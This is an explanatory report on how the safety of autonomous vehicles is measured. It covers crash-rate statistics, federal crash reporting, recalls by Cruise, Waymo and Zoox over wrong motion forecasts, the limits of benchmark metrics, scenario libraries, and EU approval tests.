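Showing that the death rate is below the human rate is easier than measuring it. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20% would take 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, which Waymo would need about 42 years to drive at its current pace. Injuries require far fewer miles. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a fleet does better, and Waymo drives that far in about a week.

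Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot establish safety by test driving alone. Waymo's growth has weakened this argument for crashes and injuries, because its record is now long enough to be informative about them. The argument still applies to deaths, and it applies more strongly to an operator with a small fleet.

### What operators have to report

The federal crash reports go to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) has set the reporting rules since 16 June 2025 and applies when a self-driving system was active at any time in the 30 seconds before a crash on a public road.

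The operator has five days to report a crash if someone dies or goes to hospital, if any vehicle involved hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, if an airbag opens, or if a vehicle needs towing. Reports of less severe crashes are due by the middle of the following month if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Below that limit, the operator must report a crash only if its car was the only vehicle involved or struck something. Late or untruthful reports can cost the operator up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

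The new $1,000 limit brings the reports closer to those that people make to the police. It also excludes light bumps from other drivers at red lights, so a fall in the number of reports after June 2025 is not evidence that the cars improved.

Operators can ask NHTSA to keep three fields from the public:

- the version of the driving software
- whether the car was within its operational design domain
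- the written description of the crash.

NHTSA can deny a request for confidentiality, but it withholds the information until its chief counsel has decided, according to its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. Although the operator has to mark the specific words it considers confidential, Teoh and colleagues found some descriptions blacked out completely. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* objects to withholding the descriptions because they help safety researchers and the public understand how a crash happened. The other two fields matter just as much. Without the software version, an outsider can't tell whether crashes became more common after an update.

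Operators do not have to report how many cars they run or how far the cars drive. IIHS recommends requiring them to report miles by month and location, with driverless and supervised miles listed separately. Its president, David Harkey, accepts that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" but considers the current data inadequate for monitoring a large expansion.

Bills in Congress would change this. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a draft, the SELF DRIVE Act, that would require manufacturers to report serious crashes to a national database and their total self-driving miles every quarter. According to congress.wiki, an unofficial guide to legislation, another bill would require companies to report unplanned stops and to break down their miles every month by software version, type of road, location and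 whether anyone was in the car.

Stops matter because a car can cause danger without hitting anything. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reports that the head of NHTSA saw a "clear pattern" of self-driving cars getting in the way of emergency vehicles. If a car delays an ambulance without a crash, its operator's crash rate does not include the delay.

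### Fleets that disclose less

In the institute's own data, Cruise's driverless cars had 41 crashes that a reasonable person might have reported, and Waymo's had 64. Cruise did not publish the mileage needed to compare the two, so the study has no crash rate for Cruise.

Tesla is the most prominent current example. It launched a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with human safety monitors in the cars. Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) took its count from the federal reports. Fortune (2026) reported that Tesla was withholding the crash descriptions at the time as confidential business information. Outsiders therefore could not judge the crashes' severity or causes.

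In May 2026 Tesla withdrew the confidentiality claims and refiled its older reports, making the crash descriptions public. Electrek counted 17 crashes between July 2025 and March 2026, all with a safety monitor present. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that a remote operator was driving in at least two of them. In one, the operator took over after the monitor asked for help, then drove up a kerb and into a metal fence. That crash provides evidence about Tesla's remote driving but hardly any about its software.

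The 17 crashes still can't be converted to a rate without the number of miles driven. The rate would be very bad if the cars had driven one million miles (17 per million), but close to Waymo's if they had driven 13 million (1.3 per million). A comparison with Waymo's driverless record would also need to account for the safety monitors, who may have prevented other crashes.

Tesla publishes a crash rate for Autopilot, its driver assistance system. Fortune reports it as one crash every 6.36 million miles in the third quarter of 2025, or 0.16 per million. That is one-eighth of Waymo's 1.28, but the difference doesn't show that Autopilot is safer, because a human driver supervises Autopilot and the two rates use different definitions of a crash and cover different roads. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* warns that manufacturers' own rates can't be compared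 with other data unless crashes and miles are defined consistently. In June 2026 Senator Markey's office (2026) complained to NHTSA of "serious statistical problems" in Tesla's safety data.

### One system in its own cities

For Waymo, the evidence for the fourth claim is strong. An outside team using its own method found a large reduction in crashes, and only implausibly large errors in the mileage figures or the team's judgements would eliminate that reduction. The result applies to Waymo's driverless cars on ordinary streets in the cities studied, since the study excluded freeways.

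When Waymo enters a new city, it has almost no crash record there, as was the case in Austin. It soon drives enough miles to assess ordinary crashes. Human drivers would have about 12 police-reported crashes in three million miles. A fleet that crashed as often would have less than a 1% chance of having four or fewer, so a count that low would be good evidence that Waymo crashes less often than human drivers. Waymo has since driven five times that distance in Austin, enough for a much firmer result than the institute's. But the first passengers in a city ride before such evidence exists, and serious crashes take far longer to assess.

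New software raises a similar difficulty. In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) quotes the safety researcher Lorenzo Strigini, who points out that RAND's arithmetic assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. But Waymo has used many versions of its software over its 220 million miles. If a new version drives 16 million miles in its first four weeks without a death, the upper limit on its death rate is still 19 per 100 million miles, about 17 times RAND's figure for human drivers.

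The older miles still provide some evidence about the new version if it differs only slightly. A rise in ordinary crashes would also give an early warning. At the rate in the institute's study, there would be about 20 such crashes in 16 million miles, and a version that doubled the rate would have about 41. Waymo's engineers could spot such a rise within weeks. Outsiders could do so only if they knew which version was driving and how many miles it had driven.

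The crash record is least informative about the prediction model. Waymo's car was standing still in 28 of its 64 crashes, and 13 of the 64 were two-car crashes in which the other vehicle hit it from behind. The researchers judged that the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor in only ten. Even if a wrong forecast had caused all ten, that would be too few to tell a good prediction model from a mediocre one. The crash reports also describe what the car did, but rarely what its software predicted other road users would do. Outsiders usually learn of a faulty forecast only when a company gives it as the reason for a recall.

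## Two recalls for wrong predictions

In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles or their software must describe it in a recall report to NHTSA. In two such reports, companies attributed collisions to wrong predictions. In March 2023 a Cruise car ran into the back of a bus in San Francisco, and in December 2023 two Waymo cars hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix. Nobody was hurt. Both companies had already updated the software when they filed, so no cars had to go to a workshop.

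### The bus in San Francisco

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) describes an incident on 23 March involving a car operating without a driver and an articulated bus, which has two sections connected by a flexible joint.

1. The bus pulled out of a stop in front of the car, and the software detected both sections.
2. As the bus moved into the car's lane, its rear section hid the front one.
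3. The software forecast that the hidden front section would keep moving forward and that the rear section would follow it.
4. The bus slowed down, but the car was still relying on that forecast and braked too late.

The car hit the bus at about 10 mph, according to Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls*, which calls the bus's behaviour "reasonable and predictable". Cruise describes the damage to the car as minor, while a Reuters report in Claims Journal (2023) calls it moderate.

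The forecast had some basis, because the rear of a bus follows the front and a bus that has just left a stop usually keeps going. The mistake was to give more weight to the expected movement of the front section, which the car could no longer see, than to the actual movement of the rear section, which it could see.

A small delay was enough to cause the crash. If the bus had already stopped and the car was braking at 5 m/s² (an assumed figure), an impact at 10 mph, or 4.5 m/s, means that the car was short of stopping distance by

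4.5² / (2 × 5) ≈ 2 m

A car travelling at 20 mph covers 2 m in less than a quarter of a second.

Cruise traced the fault to a software release of 12 January 2023, ten weeks before the crash. The recall covered all 300 driving systems running the affected software, and Cruise had updated them all by 25 March. It has said that the update improved performance near articulated vehicles but has not explained what changed.

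### What Cruise's tests had missed

Cruise's cars met buses like this one every day, so its logs must have contained many of them. The fault occurred only when the car saw both sections, lost sight of the front one, and the bus then slowed down close ahead within a few seconds. The recalled versions include the January release and early versions of a February one, so Cruise apparently missed the problem in its checks at least twice.

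An open-loop test could have exposed the error. The bus slowed for reasons unrelated to the Cruise car, so running the prediction model on a recording of a similar event would have shown the forecast bus driving on while the real one stopped. The test would have needed the car's own tracks, in which the bus's front section disappeared from view, and someone would have had to check the results for that kind of scene.

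It is unclear whether Cruise had such a recording. Its logs may have contained no close match, or several in which the forecast was wrong but the car was too far back to hit anything. The second case would be more troubling, because a search for large errors near articulated vehicles could have found the fault before the crash. Cruise reports that the fault caused no other collisions, but does not say how many forecasts were wrong.

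### The pickup truck in Phoenix

On 11 December 2023 a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards through Phoenix. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the tow truck was driving straight ahead in the shared center turn lane, and the pickup stuck out into the travel lane to its right. A Waymo car approaching from behind in that travel lane hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup.

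The pickup was being towed backwards, so its front wheels, which steer, were at the rear. Because they were turned, the pickup kept travelling at an angle and off to one side instead of falling into line behind the truck, as a towed vehicle normally does. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the wrong forecast to this "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two vehicles.

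Neither document describes the path the software forecast. The software may have forecast that the pickup would swing back behind the tow truck and clear the lane, or it may have treated the pickup as a separate vehicle that would drive off in the direction it was pointing. These would be different faults, and an engineer at another company would need to know which one occurred to check for the same fault.

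The second collision shows that the fault was repeatable, because two cars with the same software met the same truck and made the same mistake. Two human drivers might also have both misjudged the truck, but they would not have shared the same faulty reasoning with hundreds of other drivers.

The recall covered 444 of Waymo's fifth-generation driving systems with software from before 20 December 2023. The affected versions date back to March 2022, so testing may have missed the fault for 21 months. The likely reason here is a lack of examples. Waymo had driven more than 10 million driverless miles by February 2024, and called such an encounter "exceptionally rare". Its logs presumably contained plenty of tow trucks, but few or none with a pickup trailing across two lanes. Engineers could have simulated the situation, but only if they had thought of it.

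Waymo began installing new software nine days after the collisions and finished on 12 January 2024. As with Cruise, the published account does not explain how the new software handles the situation that the old software got wrong.

### Would a public benchmark have caught them?

Public datasets vary in how finely they label vehicles. WOMD has one category for cars, lorries and buses. Argoverse 2's forecasting data have a category for buses, but only its separate sensor dataset has one for articulated buses. nuScenes also labels articulated buses, with a box around each section. None of the three has a category for a car or pickup being towed.

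A researcher could use the nuScenes labels to measure a model's error on articulated buses alone, though the dataset's 5.5 hours of driving contain few of them. But testing on even a large collection of these buses would probably have missed Cruise's fault, which was in how its software linked the two sections. A benchmark that shows the bus as one box, or as two unrelated boxes, doesn't test that link. WOMD's tracks also use later sensor readings, which removes some of the confusion when a moving object disappears from view.

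Waymo's prediction fault would be easier to represent. Benchmark tracks include a vehicle's position and heading, so they would show a pickup pointing one way and moving another, but such a pickup would be hard to find. WOMD's 574 hours amount to roughly 7,200 miles at about 12.5 mph, the average speed in the logs for Waymo's scaling study. If a fleet met such a pickup once in 10 million miles, a random sample of that size would have less than one chance in a thousand of containing one. WOMD is not a random sample, but Waymo describes searching for interactions such as merges and turns, which would have found a badly towed truck only by chance.

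Even if a benchmark had included one of these cases, the average score would hardly have changed. Argoverse 2 has about 25,000 test scenes and scores one road user in each. BANet, the model that led its ranking in 2022, had an average minFDE of 1.36 m. If it had been 10 m off in one scene instead, the average would have risen by

(10 − 1.36) / 25,000 ≈ 0.0003 m

One such scene would shift the average by a third of a millimetre. It would take about 58 of them to shift it by 2 cm, the gap between BANet and its closest rival. In a larger closed test set, a single bad forecast would shift the average even less.

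### Other recalls that name prediction

The clearest later case is a crash in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025 involving an empty robotaxi from Zoox, which Amazon owns. As the robotaxi approached, a car crept out of a driveway. The robotaxi's software predicted that the car would pull out, so the robotaxi slowed and steered right. The car instead stopped to let it pass, and the two collided (Reuters, in Claims Journal, 2025). Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) attributes the crash to an "inaccurately confident prediction" and limits the fault to speeds above 40 mph.

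Unlike the bus and the pickup, this is an everyday situation, and public datasets must contain many cars waiting at driveways. But the usual metrics could fail to reveal the fault. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.95 to the car pulling out and 0.05 to it stopping, and the predicted stopping path ends 0.2 m from where the car actually stopped. The minFDE is 0.2 m, an excellent score. The brier-minFDE is 0.2 + 0.95² = 1.10, much better than BANet's winning average of 1.92.

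Cruise had also filed an earlier recall over a forecast. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022) describes a Cruise car turning left at a junction as another car approached at about 40 mph in a right-turn lane with a 25 mph limit. Cruise's software forecast that the oncoming car would turn right, into the Cruise car's path, so the Cruise car braked hard in the junction. The other car went straight on and hit it near the back. The police put most of the blame on the other driver, and Cruise argued that its car had chosen the less dangerous of two risks.

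| Company and crash date | Systems recalled | Wrong forecast | Earliest affected software | Fix on all cars | First recall report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cruise, 3 June 2022 | 80 | Oncoming car would turn right | 13 May 2022 | 6 July 2022 | 29 August 2022 |
| Cruise, 23 March 2023 | 300 | Bus would keep moving | 12 January 2023 | 25 March 2023 | 3 April 2023 |
| Waymo, 11 December 2023 | 444 | Movement of towed pickup (path not disclosed) | 17 March 2022 | 12 January 2024 | 13 February 2024 |
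| Zoox, 8 April 2025 | 270 | Car in driveway would pull out | 1 August 2024 | 17 April 2025 | 1 May 2025 |

Other recalls up to November 2026 were for different faults. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) concerns cars that could lose track of a person lying beside them. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles twice, once over closed freeway lanes and once over police hand signals.

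The number of recalls attributed to prediction probably understates how often wrong forecasts contribute to recalled faults. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067*, about unexpected braking, lists prediction among the systems that the company improved, along with perception and planning. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), from the self-driving company Avride, covers test cars that could move into the next lane without leaving enough room for the vehicle there. A wrong forecast of that vehicle's movement could lead to such a manoeuvre, but Avride does not name prediction as the cause. A company that drives with a single end-to-end network may have no separate prediction stage to identify as the cause.

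### What the filings revealed

The companies call these recalls voluntary. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the full version of its filing on the bus crash, gives transparency as a reason for submitting it. But when Cruise filed its 2022 report, NHTSA said the law required it, as Euronews (2022) reported. Waymo's report on the pickup also refers to its "notification obligations".

The legal duty made more information public. Waymo told NHTSA about the collisions within four days, but published its explanation only when it filed the recall, about two months after they happened. Outsiders might have learned little from a crash report alone, because operators can ask NHTSA to withhold the description. The recall filings listed the affected software versions, the dates and the number of systems. They also included details missing from the companies' own posts, such as the pickup's turned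 wheels and the January release that introduced Cruise's fault.

The day after Waymo's first report, NHTSA sent the company a letter, *ADS Software Error May Cause Crash* (2024), requiring it to identify the component and explain how it had decided which systems were affected. Waymo's amended report, dated two days later, does both, but it lists the cause of the defect as "NR", for "not reported". Cruise's report on the bus also lists the cause as "NR".

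Several other things remain undisclosed in both cases:

- *How the company tested the fix.* Cruise mentions testing and "extensive simulation", and Waymo says that it tested its update rigorously. Neither gives the number of tests, the pass mark or the results.
- *Whether the fix made other forecasts worse.* A model that reacts sooner to a slowing bus may also brake for buses that are not stopping.
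- *What kind of software failed.* Cruise's account of one section following the other sounds like a rule that an engineer wrote, but a neural network could have learned the same pattern. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the failure has anything to do with models like DriveGPT.
- *How often the same mistake had occurred without a collision.*

The missing test results matter because a company can be wrong about its own fix. Waymo's cars had been passing stopped school buses with their red lights flashing, and Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) states that all affected cars had received an update. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a review of that fix in November 2026, covering 2,895 vehicles, because most of the violations had happened after Waymo said the update was complete. The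 stated fault was that cars set off again too early, not that they made a wrong forecast, but the episode is still a reason to want more than a company's assurance that a problem "would not recur", as Cruise put it.

Other developers could also turn the bus and pickup incidents into tests for their own cars if they had enough detail. The filings describe the events in words but omit the tracks, speeds and distances needed to rebuild them accurately.

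### The case for relying on the operator

The recalls are also the best argument for closed fleet data. Only Cruise had the recording of what its car detected and predicted before it hit the bus. Outsiders could not tell whether a sensor failure, a wrong prediction or weak brakes had caused the crash. Cruise had a team investigating within an hour and a fix on every car within two days.

Zoox's response shows how useful simulation can be when a company has the recording of a crash. Zoox stopped all its driverless cars on the day of the collision. Two days later, after simulating the event, it concluded that the fault appeared only above 40 mph and resumed driving on slower roads. It then tested new software in simulation and on cars with safety drivers, and had installed it on the whole fleet nine days after the crash. An outside laboratory using a public dataset could not have done any of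 this as quickly, and possibly could not have done it at all.

An update can also correct a mistake in every car at once, while a human driver who learns from a crash improves only their own driving. But Cruise's January release had spread its fault through the fleet in the same way. A fast repair shows that the company responds well after a crash, but it doesn't show that its earlier tests were good enough. In all four cases in the table, the company identified the fault only after a collision.

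The argument therefore supports letting operators keep and use detailed logs, which few people dispute. It is a weaker reason for keeping the test results private, because Cruise could have installed its update on 25 March and published the simulation results a month later without delaying the repair.

### Why these cases don't give a failure rate

The two recalls prove that a prediction fault can pass a large operator's tests and cause a collision. How common such faults are can't be determined from the recalls alone, because calculating a rate also requires knowing how many opportunities there were for the fault to occur.

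Cruise mentions more than a million driverless miles, but the faulty software had been in use for only ten weeks, and Cruise does not say how many of those miles were driven in that period. The number of times its cars followed an articulated bus out of a stop would be even more useful. Waymo's two collisions involved the same towed pickup, so they are closer to one event than two, and the company has not published how many similar vehicles its cars passed safely.

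The 2022 recall comes closest to giving an incident rate. Cruise reported one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns across traffic. A standard 95% confidence interval puts the true rate between about one in 22,000 turns and one in 4.9 million. Cruise's count also includes only turns that ended in a crash, so it leaves out any turn where the car braked for the same wrong forecast but no other vehicle was close enough to hit it.

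Recalls also cover only the faults that somebody notices and that the company or NHTSA decides are safety defects. A company that investigates minor collisions carefully may therefore file more recalls than one that does not. The number of vehicles recalled mostly reflects how many were running the software, rather than how dangerous the fault is. Waymo's recalls grew from 444 systems in 2024 to 4,488 vehicles in November 2026 largely because its fleet had grown.

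An operator could measure the rate directly if its logs store each forecast alongside what happened next. It could count how many times a car followed an articulated bus, and in how many of those cases the forecast put the bus more than, say, 5 m too far ahead. That count would include the wrong forecasts that did no harm, which probably far outnumber those that led to recalls.

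## Shared scenario libraries and their use in approval

A recall report describes a collision in words, rarely in enough detail for another company to recreate it. Scenario libraries help because each entry describes a traffic situation precisely enough for different developers to run the same test. The largest public collection has more than 250,000 entries. European and UN approval rules now rely partly on scenarios, but scenario tests usually evaluate the whole car rather than its forecasts, and manufacturers keep much of the evidence behind an approval.

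### From an event to a test

A scenario can start from a recording, a crash report or someone's imagination. Engineers first describe it in words, for example "a slower vehicle moves into the car's lane", and call this a functional scenario. They then turn it into a logical scenario by listing the quantities that can vary, such as speeds and distances, and giving each one a range. Picking one value from every range produces a concrete scenario, which they can run as a test in a simulator or on a track.

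The table shows the last two stages for a cut-in, with invented ranges.

| Part | Logical scenario | One concrete test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Road layout | Two lanes, straight or curved | Two lanes, straight |
| Actors | Self-driving car, plus a car, van, motorcycle or bicycle | Self-driving car and a van |
| Speed of the self-driving car | 30 to 60 km/h | 50 km/h |
| Speed of the other vehicle | 10 to 50 km/h | 20 km/h |
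| Gap when it enters the lane | 3 to 40 m | 10 m |
| Pass criterion | No collision, if the gap is large enough to avoid one | No collision |

The ranges largely determine how hard the test is. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's approval rules for driverless vehicles, requires manufacturers to support their choice of ranges with evidence, such as driving data or accident research. Under the regulation, values for critical situations should also not be limited to those already in databases. Otherwise, a manufacturer could leave out conditions its fleet had not yet encountered.

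### A cut-in with numbers

In the concrete test above, the car approaches the van at 30 km/h, or 8.33 m/s. The time to collision (TTC) is the time until they touch if neither changes speed:

TTC = gap / closing speed = 10 / 8.33 = 1.2 s

The EU regulation measures the TTC when the van is more than 30 cm inside the car's lane. The car must avoid a collision if the TTC at that moment is above a limit. The regulation's table of limits follows the formula

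limit = v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

where v is the closing speed, β is the car's hardest braking (6 m/s²), ρ is the time it takes to start braking (0.1 s) and τ is the time the brakes take to reach full force (0.3 s). Multiplying each term by v turns it into a distance. The car closes in by vρ before it starts braking and by about another vτ/2 because the brakes build up gradually. It then needs v²/(2β) to get rid of the speed difference. For the van, the limit is

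8.33/12 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.94 s

which corresponds to a gap of 7.9 m. With a gap of 10 m, the car therefore has to avoid the van. With a gap of 7 m, the TTC would be 0.84 s, and a collision would not by itself mean that the car had failed. The formula also applies only if the van was visible for at least 0.72 s before it cut in.

For a shuttle with standing passengers, the regulation uses a much gentler braking rate of 2.4 m/s². This raises the limit to 1.9 s, or a gap of 15.8 m, so a shuttle 10 m behind the van would not have to avoid it.

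TTC is easy to calculate but can miss danger. If the van enters the lane 3 m ahead at the same speed as the car, the closing speed is zero and the TTC is infinite, although the car would probably hit the van if the van braked hard. In October 2026 the European Commission presented research on such measures to a UN working group. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, the research used a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. When a randomly chosen crash was compared with a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving, TTC ranked the crash as more dangerous about 83% of the time, and the distance to the vehicle ahead did so 88% of the time.

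### Formats and libraries

ASAM OpenSCENARIO is a file format, not a library. ASAM, a standards association for the vehicle industry, publishes it alongside OpenDRIVE, a format for describing roads. An OpenSCENARIO file lists the actors and what triggers their actions, such as a van starting to change lanes when the gap falls to 12 m. A newer version can also express ranges and constraints, so one description can produce many tests. Two simulators that read the same file may still give different results, because each has its own models of tyres, sensors and other drivers.

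The University of Warwick and the data company Deepen AI created Safety Pool, the largest public scenario library. Safety Pool's *Introduction* (2021) describes it as a "secure repository" and lists the World Economic Forum and a British government centre among its supporters. James's *Safety Pool Scenario Database explained* (2023) reports that the library had more than 250,000 scenarios when its creators opened it to the public in September 2022.

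According to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, users earn credits by submitting scenarios, which Safety Pool scores for originality and validity, and spend those credits to see other scenarios. This gives companies a reason to contribute, but researchers with no scenarios to submit have a harder time judging what the collection covers.

People and organisations other than car makers also contribute scenarios. University of Warwick's *China welcomes world’s largest scenario database for autonomous vehicle safety* announces a partnership with a Chinese vehicle-data company to add situations from China. According to University of Warwick's *World’s first open online platform gives public a voice*, members of the public can use an online tool to design scenarios based on their own experience or on what they expect from self-driving cars. Published counts of enrolled organisations range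 from more than 150 to more than 200, though an enrolled organisation may not have contributed any scenarios.

It is unclear how many of the scenarios come from operators' real incidents. Deepen AI's *Safety Pool Announces 100,000 Self-Driving Test Scenarios Ready For Download* reports that an investor wants every car accident added to the library. But companies earn credits for original and valid scenarios, which can be invented, so a company can gain access without sharing any of its own crashes.

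CommonRoad, from the Technical University of Munich, is an open collection of scenarios for testing planners. Each file contains the lanes, the other road users, a starting position and a goal for the planner to reach. To make results comparable, a CommonRoad benchmark also specifies the vehicle model and the formula that scores the planned path. Some scenarios come from recorded traffic, while others are handmade or come from a traffic simulator.

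ScenarioNet, whose shared format UniTraj uses, converts public driving datasets so that one simulator can replay them all. The number of scenarios depends on which datasets a user converts. Feng and colleagues combined recordings from 15 cities this way. Operators contribute indirectly by releasing datasets such as WOMD, but they choose what to release.

Restricting a library helps with approval because developers can't tune their cars to tests they haven't seen. The University of Warwick says British regulators will use Safety Pool to approve self-driving systems. If developers can obtain the same scenarios with credits, regulators will need to vary the speeds and distances or withhold some scenarios.

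### Testing the car and testing the forecast

A car can pass the cut-in test without predicting anything. If the gap is 10 m and the car loses a quarter of a second before full braking, it can wait until the van is in its lane and then brake at about 4.4 m/s². If it predicted the manoeuvre one second earlier, when the gap was 18.3 m, it would need to brake at only about 2.1 m/s². Predicting the manoeuvre is better driving and gives the traffic behind more time to react, but the car passes either way. The EU regulation requires "anticipatory behaviour" when vehicles cut in but sets no figure for it.

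Other tests do depend on a forecast. For example, a car turning right across the path of a cyclist who is going straight has to judge where the cyclist will be a few seconds later. If the car fails the test, the result does not show whether the cause was perception, prediction or planning.

Testing the prediction model alone requires a realistic motion history. A scripted van may follow a perfect line and then change lanes along a smooth curve. Real drivers wander towards the lane marking, hesitate and adjust their speed, and a car's sensors add noise to the track. A model may fail to predict a scripted cut-in because the signs it learned to recognise are absent, or predict it too easily because the van never hesitates.

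It also requires a justified range of futures. Suppose that in real traffic 30% of vans in a certain position cut in. A good model would give a cut-in a probability of 0.3. For a model that gives it a probability of p, the average squared error in real traffic is

0.3 × (1 − p)² + 0.7 × p²

If vans cut in 30% of the time, a model that predicts a cut-in with probability p = 0.3 has an expected squared error of 0.21, the lowest possible value, while a model that is certain of a cut-in has an expected error of 0.70. In a scripted test where the van always cuts in, the error is (1 − p)², so the first model scores 0.49 and the overconfident one scores a perfect 0. A developer who tuned the model on such tests would train it to predict a cut-in from every van, and the car would brake for vans that stay in their lane.

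Each recorded scene provides the history but shows only one outcome. To estimate the 30% chance of a cut-in, a developer would have to find many similar scenes and count how many included one. With 100 scenes, the uncertainty would be about plus or minus nine percentage points. For rare situations, only a large fleet is likely to have enough examples, but its operator could publish the frequencies and keep the recordings private.

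Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues, who sorted WOMD's paths by type, point out that testing by scenario was already established for whole vehicles but not for prediction models. They propose measuring both the forecast error in each scenario and its effect on the car's driving. An error about a pedestrian in front of the car would then count for more than one about a pedestrian behind it. They also cite an existing framework that tests prediction models in simulated scenarios, but think tests on real driving data are also necessary.

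### Why no list is complete

Developers usually start from the operational design domain when arguing that a set of scenarios covers it. The EU regulation describes this method.

1. List the roads, weather, road users and operating limits in the domain.
2. Combine each kind of road user with the things it might do. The regulation's example table has ten events for vehicles, including braking, cutting in and entering the road.
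3. Match each event with a suitable response, such as yielding or stopping.
4. Add critical situations and technical failures, using both recorded data and expert analysis.

The result is a grid, and coverage is the share of its cells that the developer has tested. The number of cells grows quickly. A cut-in with six closing speeds, ten gaps, five sideways speeds, three kinds of vehicle, four road shapes and five combinations of light and weather has

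6 × 10 × 5 × 3 × 4 × 5 = 18,000

variants. At ten minutes each, running them all on a test track would take 375 eight-hour days. Developers can shorten the list by testing every pair of values at least once, which takes far fewer tests (at least 60 here, one for each combination of gap and closing speed). But this can miss a fault that needs three conditions at once, as Cruise's did.

Tests can also fill every cell of a grid and still miss important situations. The regulation's example includes buses among the road users and a braking vehicle ahead among the events. A test with a braking bus would fill the cell for that combination, whether or not part of the bus had disappeared from the car's view. No cell represents a pickup being towed backwards at an angle.

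A developer can use statistics to estimate how much is missing from the recordings. If the developer sorts N recorded events into types, and n₁ of those types occur exactly once, the chance that the next event will be of a new type is roughly n₁/N. With 10,000 events and 40 types that occur once, it is 0.4%. This estimate, known as Good–Turing, assumes that future traffic resembles the recordings. It also depends on how finely the developer defines the types. For example, if all buses count as one type, a bus with a hidden front section would not be counted as new.

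A better check is to compare the collection with independent recordings, as the helicopter study of robotaxis in Phoenix did for WOMD. Even a good match leaves some doubt, because roads and vehicles change and both sets of recordings may lack very rare events.

### What the EU tests

Regulation 2022/1426 applies to driverless vehicles in a predefined area or on a fixed route, and to automated valet parking. A national approval authority, or a testing organisation acting for it, must conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests wherever they are relevant to the vehicle's operational design domain. The vehicle has to

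- avoid a vehicle ahead that brakes at 6 m/s² or harder until it stops
- avoid pedestrians who cross at up to 5 km/h and cyclists who cross at up to 15 km/h in plain view, while driving at up to 60 km/h
- slow down by at least 20 km/h before any impact with a pedestrian or cyclist who was hidden from view
- respond to cut-ins by cars, motorcycles and bicycles, including some that are too close to avoid
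- avoid a stationary obstacle that comes into view when the vehicle ahead swerves
- avoid emergency braking for harmless objects, such as a small branch.

Other tests cover junctions, roundabouts, roadworks and parking. Manufacturers know this list in advance, but the authority chooses the combinations of speed, position and road shape, which makes it harder to prepare a car for the exact test. The authority can also add scenarios. It must record its choices so that others can repeat the test.

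Manufacturers may use simulation to test further scenarios, but not to replace these physical tests. They have to show that the simulator's results match physical tests and explain how uncertain the simulated results are. The authority may run its own physical tests to check this. This precaution is sensible because planners that scored nearly as well as humans in NAVSIM did far worse in three other simulators.

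*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added tests for valet parking, as a first step towards lifting the limit of 1,500 registrations a year for each type of driverless vehicle. The authority sets the pass criteria for these tests, but the manufacturer defines the smallest road user its system must detect. The tests then place an object of that size in up to eight positions, for example behind a curve or at the top of a ramp.

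The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's research service, has published guidance on generating scenarios and setting safety targets. The JRC (2025) later added guidance on the authority's own tests and the operational design domain.

### Evidence that stays closed

The tests are only part of an approval, because they can't show that a vehicle is safe enough overall. As an indicative target, the regulation suggests at most one death per ten million hours of operation. By the arithmetic used for Waymo's crash record, demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take

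3 / 0.0000001 = 30 million hours

without a death. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles that each drove 12 hours a day would need more than four and a half years. Manufacturers therefore have to argue from scenarios, simulations and an analysis of possible hazards, and most of that material is not public.

| Evidence | Who keeps it | Who can examine it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Description of the system and its safety concept | Approval authority | Authority and its testing organisation |
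| Hazard analysis, choice of scenarios, validation results | Manufacturer | Authority, for example at the manufacturer's offices |
| Yearly report on safety-related events | Approval authority | Other EU authorities and the Commission |
| Data behind that report | Manufacturer | The same authorities, on request |

The hazard analysis must cover situations in which the system wrongly predicts how other road users will react. But the regulation does not require a forecasting score such as minFDE, or separate results for the prediction model.

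Assessors must be qualified in two international standards for vehicle safety. They examine the documents, make spot checks and judge whether the manufacturer's scenarios give "reasonable coverage". They also audit the manufacturer's safety management system, which is its procedures for developing, testing and updating the vehicle. The certificate for that system lasts up to three years, but the authority can withdraw it if the manufacturer does not immediately fix any serious problems the authority finds.

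After approval, manufacturers must report serious events without delay and some other problems within a month. EU authorities receive more information than the American public does, because the yearly figures should be rates per hour or per kilometre rather than crash counts without the distance driven, and the vehicle must record which software version was running at each event.

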